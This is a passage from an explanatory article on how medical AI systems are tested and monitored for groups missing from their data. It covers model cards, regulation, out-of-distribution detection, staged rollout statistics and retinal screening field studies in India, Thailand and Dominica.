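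| Group | Share of register | Patients tested | With disease | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, tabletop camera, aged 18–39 | 10% | 240 | 12 | 92% (62–100%) | With a specialist's reading |
| Hospital, tabletop camera, aged 40–79 | 54% | 1,640 | 200 | 92% (87–95%) | Alone |
| Hospital, tabletop camera, aged 80 or over | 8% | 120 | 20 | 85% (62–97%) | With a specialist's reading |
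| Village clinic, handheld camera, adults | 26% | 0 | – | Not tested | None |
| Under 18, any clinic | 2% | 0 | – | Not tested | None |

An ordinary card would have reported an overall sensitivity of 91% and the first three rows. The last two rows show that 28% of the people on the register belong to groups with no test patients. Without the "share of register" column, a reader could mistake a large gap for a minor exception.

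The table also separates groups that nobody tested from groups with too few cases. The youngest adults have the same measured sensitivity as the middle group, but that result comes from 12 patients, so the model could be missing more than a third of their cases.

A study of manageable size would fill the village row. If disease is as common among village patients as in the test data, a sample of about 860, a third of the 2,600 on the register, would include 100 with disease.

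### Whose data exist

Reviews of published research suggest which rows would be empty if every developer did this. Yang, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Disparities in clinical studies of AI enabled applications from a global perspective*, examined 159 studies of AI in clinical use. By their count, high-income countries hosted 74.0% of the studies and upper-middle-income countries 23.7%. Lower-middle-income countries hosted 1.7%, and the only study in a low-income country was in Mozambique. Nearly half of the world's people live in low- and lower-middle-income countries. Ten of the studies covered several countries.

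Trial registers show a similar pattern. *Studies of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* counted 3,106 studies from 2010 to 2023, three of them in low-income countries. *Beyond the Growth* found 596 trials, which come to 668 if each is counted once for every country it ran in. Most trials therefore ran in a single country and could not show whether the system works in others.

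A raw count of studies can make coverage look more even than it is. Slightly more than half of the 116 studies reviewed in *Artificial intelligence for women's reproductive health* (2026) came from low- and middle-income countries, but high-income countries had many times more studies per woman of reproductive age.

National figures can also hide gaps within a country. Shiroma and Miller (2025), in *Representation of Rural Older Adults in AI for Health Research*, found 23 qualifying studies from 2013 to 2023 in seven databases. Only seven dealt entirely with rural people, including one that tested a retinal screening model in Chinese villages. Fourteen used rural residence only as a background variable for comparison with cities. Eleven of the 23 were from China and one was from Africa, so even the rural evidence covers few kinds of rural places.

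Many publications don't describe their patients well enough for an audit. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models in real-world clinical applications* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) found 510 studies of AI systems that were approved or in use, but had to exclude 339 because details of the patients or the system's performance were missing. Of the remaining 171 studies, 83 reported how many patients were men and how many were women.

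In those 171 studies, systems averaged 82.9% accuracy when used in the country or city where their developers built them, and 74.1% elsewhere. Clinicians averaged 77.3% and 76.3%, respectively. The systems' two averages come from different systems doing different tasks, so they don't show how much accuracy any one system loses when used elsewhere. In lower-middle-income countries, the systems averaged 76.7% and clinicians 82.2%. Chen and colleagues describe performance in underrepresented groups as comparable to that of clinicians because such differences were not statistically significant. But only about eight groups of patients came from these countries, too few to rule out a substantial deficit.

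Public summaries of medical devices are even less informative. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, reviewed the summaries of 691 such devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by 2023 and found no demographic information in 95.5% of them.

### The American card requirement and its withdrawal

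Since January 2025, US suppliers of certified health-record software have had to give users 31 facts, called source attributes, about each predictive tool they offer. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, runs the certification programme. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to the National Law Review. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls the disclosure rule the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified records.

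The attributes listed in HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) include intended use, out-of-scope use and descriptions of the training and test data. The regulation, set out in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024), also covers populations for which users should apply the tool cautiously. This comes close to requiring a "not tested" row, although a developer could comply without comparing its data with a census.

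ONC is now abolishing the requirement. It originally proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. Its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), removes only 14 but still eliminates the model cards, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the rule also ends suppliers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools, and both changes take effect on 28 December 2026.

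ONC's main reason for the removal is that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients. It also considers compliance costly, and regards the safety of algorithms as a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most public comments opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the people who actually read the cards are the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee software. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels.

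A card can be useful even if no doctor opens it, because a purchasing committee need only read it once before deciding where to use the tool. But ONC's observation shows that a card alone won't stop a busy doctor from using the tool on a patient from an untested group. The alternatives ONC names also leave gaps. Many of these tools fall outside the FDA's device review, and the nondiscrimination rule covers characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability, but not living in a village or having an old camera.

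Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to put the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to require them again with every update. A large hospital can probably insist on this more easily than a small rural one, whose patients are more likely to be missing from the data.

### Device labels and off-label use

For AI that counts as a medical device, the FDA authorises specific indications for use, which describe the condition and the patients. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, a system that detects diabetic retinopathy without a specialist. The indications limited its use to adults with diabetes who had not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy, and to photographs from one model of camera. These limits resemble the one in the invented card, although indications seldom specify the place or type of clinic so precisely.

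In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance recommending that developers describe how well their data represent the intended patients. The draft included a sample model card. Such guidance is not binding. In *Artificial intelligence in rural health care*, Huang, Williams and Helle (2025) call for mandatory validation standards instead. They also propose that states require independent validation for "rural applicability" before Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for a tool.

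An indication restricts what a manufacturer may promote, but US law generally allows doctors to use an authorised device on other patients. Such off-label use is long established with medicines, especially for children, because drug trials often excluded them. An "adults only" label therefore doesn't guarantee that the system will be used only on adults. However, doctors can see from the label that they would be relying on their own judgement in using it on a child, and hospitals can cite the label as grounds for forbidding that use.

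### The European rule on setting

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires the data for high-risk systems to be sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. The data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. Developers must identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance. Article 13 requires the instructions to include, where appropriate, the system's performance for specific groups of intended users or patients. Organisations that use the system must follow those instructions.

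Because these duties depend on the intended purpose, a developer with no village data can comply either by collecting some or by excluding village clinics from the stated purpose. Exclusion is cheaper, so the Act may lead to more accurate labels without more testing.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those in products that EU safety law already regulates, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

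### Software that refuses unfamiliar cases

Developers can also build the limits into the software, so that enforcing them doesn't depend on anyone reading a label. The simplest way is a fixed rule. The retinal system could read the patient's age from the record and the camera model from the image file, and reject any photograph taken of a child or with a handheld camera. This enforces the card's limits exactly, but only for characteristics that the software receives.

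For differences that nobody listed, developers use out-of-distribution detectors, which measure how unusual a case is compared with the training cases. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance. For a case with features z, it is the square root of

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here μ is the average of the training cases, and Σ is a matrix of how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.

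Suppose the features are a patient's age and the number of years since diagnosis, with a correlation of 0.8. For a patient who is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both, d² is 2.5. For a patient of the same age who is 1.5 standard deviations below average in years since diagnosis, d² is 22.5. If the features follow a normal distribution, a cut-off of about 6.0 would accept 95% of the training cases. The detector would accept the first patient and reject the second, even though neither of the second patient's values is unusual by itself.

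For images, developers usually apply this formula to a network's internal features. Those features may reflect the hospital more than the disease, as they did in most of the pathology models that de Jong and colleagues examined. A detector that uses them could reject images from a familiar kind of patient because the scanner is new, and accept images from an unfamiliar kind of patient if they came from the usual scanner.

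Other detectors estimate how probable an image is and refuse improbable ones. This method can fail badly. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained models that estimate these probabilities on photographs of animals and vehicles. The models rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than the kind of photographs they were trained on.

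Even a perfect detector of unusual inputs would miss people whose records look ordinary. At the rural clinic that seldom orders blood tests, some moderately ill patients have records identical to those of healthy city patients. A detector set to accept 95% of the healthy city patients would also accept about 95% of these rural patients. Mukundan and colleagues make a similar point about job applicants, who may be well represented on every recorded feature and still differ in circumstances that nobody recorded.

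Refusals also affect some people more than others. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes a Google system that clinics in Thailand used to screen for diabetic retinopathy. The system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade, often because clinics could not darken the room where nurses took the photographs. Some patients then had to travel to a specialist, even when a nurse could see nothing wrong in the image.

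In the invented district, a strict limit would exclude 28% of the people on the register, most of them at village clinics, where the alternative may be no screening. The limit gives the developer a reason to test on 860 village patients if the extra sales would pay for the study, but sales for a small or poor group may not. The US Congress addressed a similar problem with medicines in 2003 by requiring manufacturers to study many new drugs in children.

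The district could also have the software refer photographs from handheld cameras to a specialist at the hospital instead of simply refusing them. The software would withhold its own result and store the specialist's diagnosis. The village patients would still get a reading, and the stored diagnoses would become the test cases that the card lacks.

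## Releasing the system under monitoring

If a specialist reads every village photograph while the software's results stay hidden, the district learns how accurate the software is, but not what would happen if nurses acted on those results. Advocates of monitored release would let clinics use the system on people missing from the earlier tests, provided someone measures its errors and can switch it off.

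Supporters of releasing the system under monitoring argue mainly that some failures appear only in use. For example, a test on archived photographs can't show how many blurred ones a busy nurse will take, and a silent trial can't show how many patients will go to a specialist when the system refers them. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) notes that developers evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments".

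Releasing the system under monitoring evaluates it only if someone finds out which results were wrong. A clinic that waits for complaints will hear about few missed cases, because a patient who is told she has no disease has no reason to complain until her sight fails.

### A monitoring plan

Suppose a health district wants to introduce a retinal screening system at 40 village clinics. Each clinic screens 1,000 people with diabetes a year, and 2% of them have disease that needs treatment. Before the first patient arrives, the district should do five things:

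1. Set up a log of every encounter, including those in which the system gives no result. Each entry needs the clinic, camera, operator, software version, image, risk score and result, and what happened to the patient next.
2. Choose which groups to track. These should include every row of the model card, every clinic and every type of camera, so that a good average can't hide a group with bad results.
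3. Arrange for true diagnoses. Eye specialists who can't see the system's output should read photographs of the patients it flagged and of a random sample of those it cleared.
4. Write down which results will trigger a pause, who can order one and what the clinics will do in the meantime, such as sending photographs to the hospital.
5. Plan a release in stages, with a test to pass before each expansion.

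Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that Marcus Schabacker urged hospitals to decide, before they start using a device, who has the authority to take it offline. Schabacker heads ECRI, an American nonprofit that evaluates medical devices. Hospitals may need different people to override a single result, to suspend the system across a unit, and to decide whether it is safe to restart. Schabacker also doubts that requiring a clinician to look at each image protects patients, unless the hospital checks how often those clinicians catch serious errors.

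Gradual release limits the harm if the system performs badly. Suppose it detects only half of the diseased village patients. If all 40 clinics start at once, it will miss 400 people in the first year. If four clinics use it for three months, they will see about 20 diseased patients and it will miss about 10. If specialists read every photograph during that stage, the clinics can call those 10 back. But the four clinics need to include the kind where nobody has tested the system. Starting with the best-equipped clinics would be safer but would reveal little about the others.

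### What one clinic can learn in a year

Suppose the system catches all 20 diseased patients at one clinic in its first year. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses among n diseased patients is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still plausible, by the usual 95% standard, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − m)²⁰ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation that puts the limit at roughly 3/n. It works because (1 − m)ⁿ is close to e^(−nm) when m is small, and e^(−3) is about 0.05. For 20 patients, the rule gives a limit of 15%. To lower the limit to 5%, the clinic would need about 60 diseased patients without a miss, which would take three years. Lowering it to 1% would take 300 such patients and fifteen years.

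Even these figures assume that the clinic knows about every diseased patient. In practice, doctors usually examine only the people a screening test flags. With a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, a year's results would be:

| | Diseased | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Cleared | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The specialist examines the 116 flagged patients and confirms disease in 18. Nobody examines the two diseased patients whom the system cleared, so the clinic records 18 cases, all detected by the system. If the system had missed half of the 20 cases, the clinic would have recorded 10, again all detected. Statisticians call this verification bias. The drop from 18 recorded cases to 10 could point to the problem, but a year with fewer diseased patients could produce the same drop.

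The clinic can correct the bias by checking some of the people the system cleared, but missed cases are rare among them. A random 100 of the 884 would contain 0.2 missed cases on average and would have a 79% chance of containing none. Finding none would still be compatible with as many as 24 missed cases among the 884, which would mean a sensitivity of only 43%.

### Getting more out of few cases

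Random re-reading is much more informative when similar clinics pool their results. If each of the 40 clinics sends specialists the photographs of 100 randomly chosen cleared patients, the specialists will find about nine missed cases among the 4,000 people. Since they read one in every 8.84 cleared patients, the system missed an estimated 80 of the 800 cases in the whole district. Its sensitivity is probably between 83% and 95%.

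However, pooling can hide poor performance at one clinic. If the system had a sensitivity of 50% at one clinic and 90% at the other 39, the pooled sensitivity would be 89%. The district can reduce this problem by pooling only clinics with the same camera and similar patients, and by re-reading more photographs from any clinic with unusual results.

The district will also want to stop early if the results are bad. But if it ran an ordinary test at the 5% level on each month's new cases, a system with nothing wrong would have a 46% chance of setting off at least one false alarm in a year. A sequential test allows for repeated looks at the data. In the version that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the district chooses an acceptable miss rate, say 5%, and an unacceptable one, say 20%. It then keeps a running total:

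- for each missed case, add ln(0.20/0.05) = 1.39
- for each detected case, add ln(0.80/0.95) = −0.17

If the district accepts a 5% risk of pausing a good system and a 10% risk of passing a bad one, it pauses the system when the total reaches 2.89 and passes it when the total falls to −2.25. Three misses among the first ten diseased patients would lead to a pause, and 14 detections in a row would lead to a pass. One clinic would need about eight months to see 14 diseased patients, but 40 clinics would see that many in a week. The test works only if missed cases are as likely to be found as detected ones, so it suits the first stage, when specialists read every photograph.

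Proxy outcomes are measures that stand in for the true diagnosis. Some are available immediately, such as the shares of photographs the system rejects or flags. A clinic that screens 83 people a month and normally has eight with rejected photographs will notice quickly if a dirty lens raises the number to 25. Like label-free estimators, these immediate measures can't show how many results are wrong. Hospital records give slower but more direct evidence, because they show who needed laser treatment or lost vision within a year or two of an all-clear.

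### The Indian retinal screening programme

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, ARDA (automated retinal disease assessment), is used in southern India, where randomly chosen cases have been regularly re-read. Aravind Eye Hospitals began working with Google and its sister company Verily in 2018. ARDA has since screened more than 600,000 people in the state of Tamil Nadu, including some in remote areas with no ophthalmologist. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports its results from January 2019 to July 2023.

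About once a quarter, the researchers drew roughly 400 images at random from all uses of the system. Three ophthalmologists from a pool of 20 in the United States graded each image, and the study kept only images on which they reached a consensus. The published results cover 4,537 Aravind patients, with one image each, from 45 sites. The sites included specialist hospitals, diabetes clinics and vision centres where technicians examine patients and an ophthalmologist reviews the cases remotely. Rural sites supplied 38% of the patients.

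| | Severe or proliferative retinopathy | All sight-threatening disease |
|---|---|---|
| Cases, according to the graders | 146 | 398 |
| Sensitivity | 97.0% (92.6–99.2%) | 95.9% (93.0–97.4%) |
| Specificity | 96.4% (95.7–97.0%) | 94.9% (94.1–95.7%) |
| Cases the system did not refer | 0% | 3.7% |

The second column adds macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. ARDA rated four of the severe cases as moderate, but it refers moderate cases too, so all 146 patients got a referral. Because the sample included people whom ARDA had cleared, verification bias can't explain this result. By the rule of three, the true share of severe cases without a referral could still be as high as about 2%. Brant and colleagues estimate that the programme has referred at least 22,200 people with severe disease, so at that rate it would have missed roughly 450 others.

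Brant and colleagues give no separate accuracy figures for rural patients or individual sites, but every severe case at every site was referred. If rural sites had their proportional share of severe cases, about 55, the true miss rate there is probably below 5%. The average site had only three severe cases, so these data can't rule out a serious problem at any one clinic.

Several features of the study may make the system look more accurate than it is. The study left out images on which the graders disagreed, which probably removed some of the hardest ones. The graders saw only the photographs, so they and ARDA could both have missed disease outside the frame. Several of the researchers also worked for Google, which developed the system.

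The accuracy figures also exclude ungradable images. ARDA rejected 20.9% of images, whereas the graders found 13.1% unreadable. Among people over 60, ARDA rejected 32.5%. The programme refers these patients, so it doesn't wrongly clear them, but many older people must make a trip that the screening was meant to spare them.

ARDA's training data included images from Indian hospitals as well as a large American collection. Its success in Tamil Nadu therefore shows that a system can work at remote clinics in a country that supplied some of its training data, but not how it would perform in a country that supplied none.

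### When photographs and referrals fail

A smaller study in northern India had worse results. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) invited five companies to test their systems on 250 people with diabetes, using a low-cost camera. One company declined. An FDA-approved system left the study after early results showed it flagged too many healthy people. One of the three remaining systems reported retinopathy in 89% of eyes, although the reference grader found it in 27%. The best of the three had a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 96%.

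After the best system's developer had spent four months improving it, the researchers put it into use at a community health centre in Punjab, where it screened 343 people in 2022. Duggal and colleagues report that its sensitivity for any retinopathy rose to 99.6% while its specificity fell to 64.7%. These two figures appear to be reversed, because the system found retinopathy in only 124 eyes and the specialists found it in 189. Swapping the figures fits both counts and would mean the system still missed about a third of the affected eyes. It detected 79% of cases that needed a referral, but only 26.5% of eyes with macular oedema.

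The software also accepted photographs that specialists couldn't read. It rated 99.5% of eyes as gradable, while the specialists judged 50 of 686 ungradable. Of those 50 eyes, 21 had cataracts, and the software graded all 21. Tracking only rejected photographs would not have revealed this problem.

Uncontrolled lighting and power problems had made 26% of images ungradable. Darkrooms, sturdier equipment and other changes raised the gradable share to 95.6%. Agreement between the software and the specialists about image quality also rose as the optometrist gained experience, from 0 in February to 0.74 in June, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Early monitoring results at a new site may therefore reflect the operator's inexperience as much as the model's weaknesses.

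Even with better photographs, only nine of the 64 people referred followed the advice, and five went to facilities without eye care. The most common reason for not going was the harvest. Low attendance harms patients and also weakens the monitoring, because a programme that relies on hospital examinations for true diagnoses would have almost none to check the system against.

Google had run into similar problems in Thailand, in the field study where its software rejected about a fifth of the images. Beede and colleagues interviewed and observed nurses at 11 clinics. Before the software arrived, a specialist's reading could take up to ten weeks, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review. The software could in principle give a result within ten minutes. But it needed an internet connection, and one nurse said slow internet had limited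 her clinic to ten patients in two hours.

*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that the researchers changed the procedure partway through the study. Initially, every patient with an ungradable image had to see an ophthalmologist. Under the new procedure, a specialist looked at the image and the patient's records first, which saved some patients an unnecessary trip. A test on archived images would not have shown how much travel and lost work the original rule caused.

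Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in Thailand, where a regional retina specialist re-read every image as a safety measure. The software detected 91.4% of vision-threatening cases and the specialists 84.8%, with almost identical specificity, so accuracy on readable images was not the main difficulty there. But a district that relied on one such specialist to check cleared patients might overlook some of the software's misses. For this reason, both the Thai and the Aravind studies used panels of graders to establish the true diagnosis.

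### People who never reach the clinic

Monitoring covers only people who come to be screened. *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy* (Kemp, Bascaran and colleagues, 2023) reports that Dominica's national programme screens about 1,500 of an estimated 7,000 adults with diabetes each year. If retinopathy were equally common among those who weren't screened, a system with 90% sensitivity would find only 19% of the country's cases in a year, while the programme's monitoring reports would still show 90% sensitivity.

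The people who attend may also differ from those who don't. Women made up 73% of the 587 patients in the study by Kemp and colleagues, although a 2008 survey had found that diabetes was more common among the island's men. If men tend to come only when their sight is already failing, results for the men who attend won't apply to those who don't.

The software that Kemp and colleagues tested had detected 93% of referable cases in earlier Indian studies with the same camera. In Dominica, it detected 81% of the referable cases that the local grader found in readable images, and 77.5% when the count included patients with ungradable images. It graded the images only after the screening ended, as in a silent trial, so its misses didn't affect anyone's care.

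Programme staff can find out whom they are missing by comparing the screening log with a diabetes register or household survey. They can then visit a random sample of people who haven't attended, photograph their eyes and have specialists read the images. Without such visits, a group missing from the training data can stay missing from the monitoring data for as long as the programme runs.

### What regulators have asked for

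Few developers have published this kind of evidence voluntarily. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for studies of every AI device that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices had links to registered prospective trials, and three had studies of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Some manufacturers may monitor their devices without publishing the results, but other hospitals can't learn from unpublished results.

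In the United States, ongoing measurement of a device's accuracy is still mostly a recommendation. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance suggests testing at three or more geographically diverse American sites before release. It also advises manufacturers to have a "postmarket performance monitoring plan" (quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*). According to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026), the agency has made finalising the draft a priority for the 2027 fiscal year.

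In its 2025 request for comment, the FDA asked hospitals and manufacturers which performance measures and data sources they use, what triggers a closer investigation and how they respond when performance falls. It did not ask specifically how monitoring could cover small sites or groups missing from earlier tests. In November 2026, Schabacker said that ECRI had won an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in use, and was looking for hospitals to take part. According to Health Data Management, ECRI's network for reporting device problems now also covers AI. Reports to the network can reveal visible malfunctions, but they will rarely include a patient whom the system wrongly cleared.

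MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026), from the UK's medicines and devices regulator, describes a trial programme which found that validation before release may not be enough for AI devices. In September 2026, an independent commission set up by the MHRA recommended staged authorisation, which it compared to a learner driver's L-plates. New models would enter use under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation if they performed well. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) reports that the commission also wants continuous monitoring, a public source of safety information on each device and stronger enforcement powers. The government has promised a formal response.

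The FDA is considering a similar exchange for medical devices that use generative AI, and published a discussion paper on them in August (FDA, 2026). RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026) quotes the agency's warning that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test in the traditional way. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is asking whether to accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards. At a clinic that sees 20 patients with the disease a year, monitoring could take years to reveal a dangerous miss rate, unless the regulator also required manufacturers to pool results from similar clinics and re-check patients whom the device had cleared.

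## Do results from tested groups predict results for untested ones?

A single clinic may need years to discover that a system is missing too many patients, so a health district would much rather rely on results from elsewhere. The five positions first disagree about whether it can. Supporters of external validation and label-free estimates expect results to carry over, at least roughly. If a system did well at a dozen varied hospitals, they expect it to do about as well at the next one, and they expect the better of two systems to stay better. Supporters of local validation expect performance to change from site to site in ways nobody can foresee, so they would rely only on the clinic's own data.

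Researchers can test these predictions by leaving a group out of a model's training data and then scoring the model on that group. A district choosing between two products only needs the models to rank in the same order for untested groups as for tested ones, but if it is deciding whether to use any system, it needs to know how accurate the system will be for them.

### Hiding whole countries

One of the clearest experiments comes from outside medicine. Aid programmes need to know where poor people live, but household surveys are expensive, and most African countries conduct them at least four years apart. A model can instead estimate an area's wealth from a satellite image. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets for testing models on unfamiliar data, includes satellite images of 19,669 places in 23 African countries and pairs each image with an index of household assets from a survey.

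In each of five rounds, the researchers trained a model on 13 or 14 countries and tested it on four or five others. They measured the correlation between predicted and actual wealth, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. They also calculated it separately for urban and rural areas, because a model can get a high overall correlation largely by distinguishing urban areas from rural ones.

| Training images from | Tested in | All areas | Urban | Rural |
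|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–14 countries | The same countries | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 13–14 countries | Unseen countries | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| All countries, same number of images | The countries unseen above | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The overall correlation fell by only 0.04 in unseen countries, but the rural one fell by 0.11. In the last row, the same number of training images was spread over all the countries, and the rural correlation in the previously unseen ones was 0.60. So those countries were no harder to predict than the others. The rural correlation had fallen because the model lacked examples from them. The model accounted for about 36% of the variation in rural wealth with local examples and 21% without them (the squares of the correlations).

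Later methods have closed much of this gap. The usual score for the task is the lower of the urban and rural correlations, which was 0.45 for standard training in 2020. *C-Mixup* (2022) reached 0.53, though standard training scored 0.50 in the same experiments. *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts* (2025) reached 0.57 by giving the model each place's coordinates as well as its image. That is close to the 0.60 of a standard model trained with local examples. However, it is the best score among several variants, all tested on countries that researchers had been using as a test for five years. The component that processed the coordinates had also been trained on geotagged Flickr photographs, which may have included some from the hidden countries.

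*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* found that many methods for using unlabelled images from the new places did no better than standard training, and some did worse. Recent work still shows an overall drop in performance in new places. A model in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) had a correlation of 0.87 on new images from countries in its training data and 0.83 across ten held-out countries.

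*Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026) found that models using satellite images and mobile phone records ranked rural areas by wealth much better than urban ones (0.76 against 0.52). The urban areas varied less in measured wealth, which may explain part of the difference. An evaluator who relied on the African results and expected rural areas to be the weak spot would have checked the wrong places.

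### Better models usually stay better

Rankings carry over more reliably than levels. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained and tested more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on new data. On many datasets the points fell almost exactly on a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) ≈ a + b × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data)

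Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100% so that a line can fit. Suppose two models score 80% and 90% on familiar data, and 60% and 75% on new data. The line through those points predicts that a third model that scores 95% on familiar data will score about 85% on the new data.

For 219 models that classify photographs, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on a new test set. It held for old and new kinds of model, and more training or more data of the same kind only moved a model along the line.

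The line can fit almost perfectly even when accuracy falls sharply. In another satellite dataset from the *WILDS* collection, models learn from images taken before 2013 to identify what a building or piece of land is for. The test images date from 2016 to 2018. Miller and colleagues scored 162 models on the region of the world where each did worst, and the line accounted for 98.4% of the variation. Yet a standard model's accuracy in Africa fell from 69% on images from the training period to 32% on the later ones. In every other region it stayed above 55%. A buyer could have used the earlier images to pick the best model, but would have badly overestimated its accuracy on later images from Africa.

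Drawing the line requires the accuracy of at least two models on the new data, which a clinic can't measure without outcomes. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that when models' accuracies fall on a line, the rates at which pairs of models agree with each other also fall on a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept, and that agreement is scattered when accuracies are. A clinic could therefore run many models on its unlabelled records and estimate the line from their agreement. Like the other label-free methods, this relies on a pattern that the clinic can't check without outcomes.

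### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues found an exception in medicine. The task was to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using tissue slides from five Dutch hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital.

Even copies of one model differed in how accurate they were at a new hospital. The *WILDS* researchers trained the same network ten times with identical settings, changing only the random starting point. Average accuracy was 93% at the three training hospitals, 85% at a fourth and 70% at a fifth, where the standard deviation between copies was 6.4 points. They had picked the fifth hospital for the final test because its slides looked the most unusual, so in this case visual inspection gave some warning. When they moved one of that hospital's ten slides into the training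 set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71% to 83%.

Errors in the training labels can reverse the usual relation, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data have lower accuracy on new data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found this in models trained to read digits whose colour usually matched the answer. The reversal appeared when some labels were wrong and the models fitted them exactly. Stopping the training earlier restored the usual relation. Medical records often contain wrong labels, so clinical models could plausibly have the same problem.

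A strong positive correlation overall can also hide a group for which the correlation is negative. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays and tested them on a fifth. The models' accuracies on familiar images and on the whole fifth collection had a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then used an algorithm to search the fifth collection for images on which better models did worse, and found 55,000, about 77% of the collection, with a correlation of −0.60. Models that improved overall did worse on patients with some conditions of the lining of the lungs.

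Overall accuracy can rise even when accuracy falls on three quarters of the images. For example, if a new model loses two points of accuracy on 77% of the images and gains 20 points on the rest, its overall accuracy rises by about three points.

The algorithm searched for this pattern, so some of it could be an artifact of selection. Salaudeen and colleagues checked the result on models not used in the search, and randomly chosen subsets kept the usual positive correlation. But they used the same images, so we don't know whether the reversal would appear in new patients of the same kind. The search also requires outcomes, so a clinic without them couldn't use it to find out whether its patients belong to such a group.

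How often the line appears in benchmarks may be a poor guide to untested clinics. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most popular benchmarks contain no change in the misleading cues that models rely on, and that the line disappears when such a change is large enough. The pneumonia model that recognised hospitals would appear accurate on any benchmark where the hospitals kept the same disease rates.

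### Ten COVID-19 models in Britain and Spain

*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models* (Harkness, Frangi and colleagues, 2024) compares ten published designs for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays, which allows a direct check of both ranking and level for medical images. The researchers trained all ten on 20,515 X-rays from a national collection covering 25 British hospital centres. They then tested them on 824 other X-rays from that collection, 11,204 from Leeds that they had kept out of training, and 852 from a hospital in Granada, Spain. The correlations in the table below come from their published AUCs.

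| | National collection | Leeds | Granada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average AUC of the ten models | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Lowest and highest AUC | 0.63–0.75 | 0.65–0.78 | 0.59–0.71 |
| Correlation with AUCs in the national collection | – | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Best model: sensitivity | 69% | 65% | 30% |
| Best model: flagged patients who had COVID-19 | 53% | 34% | 86% |

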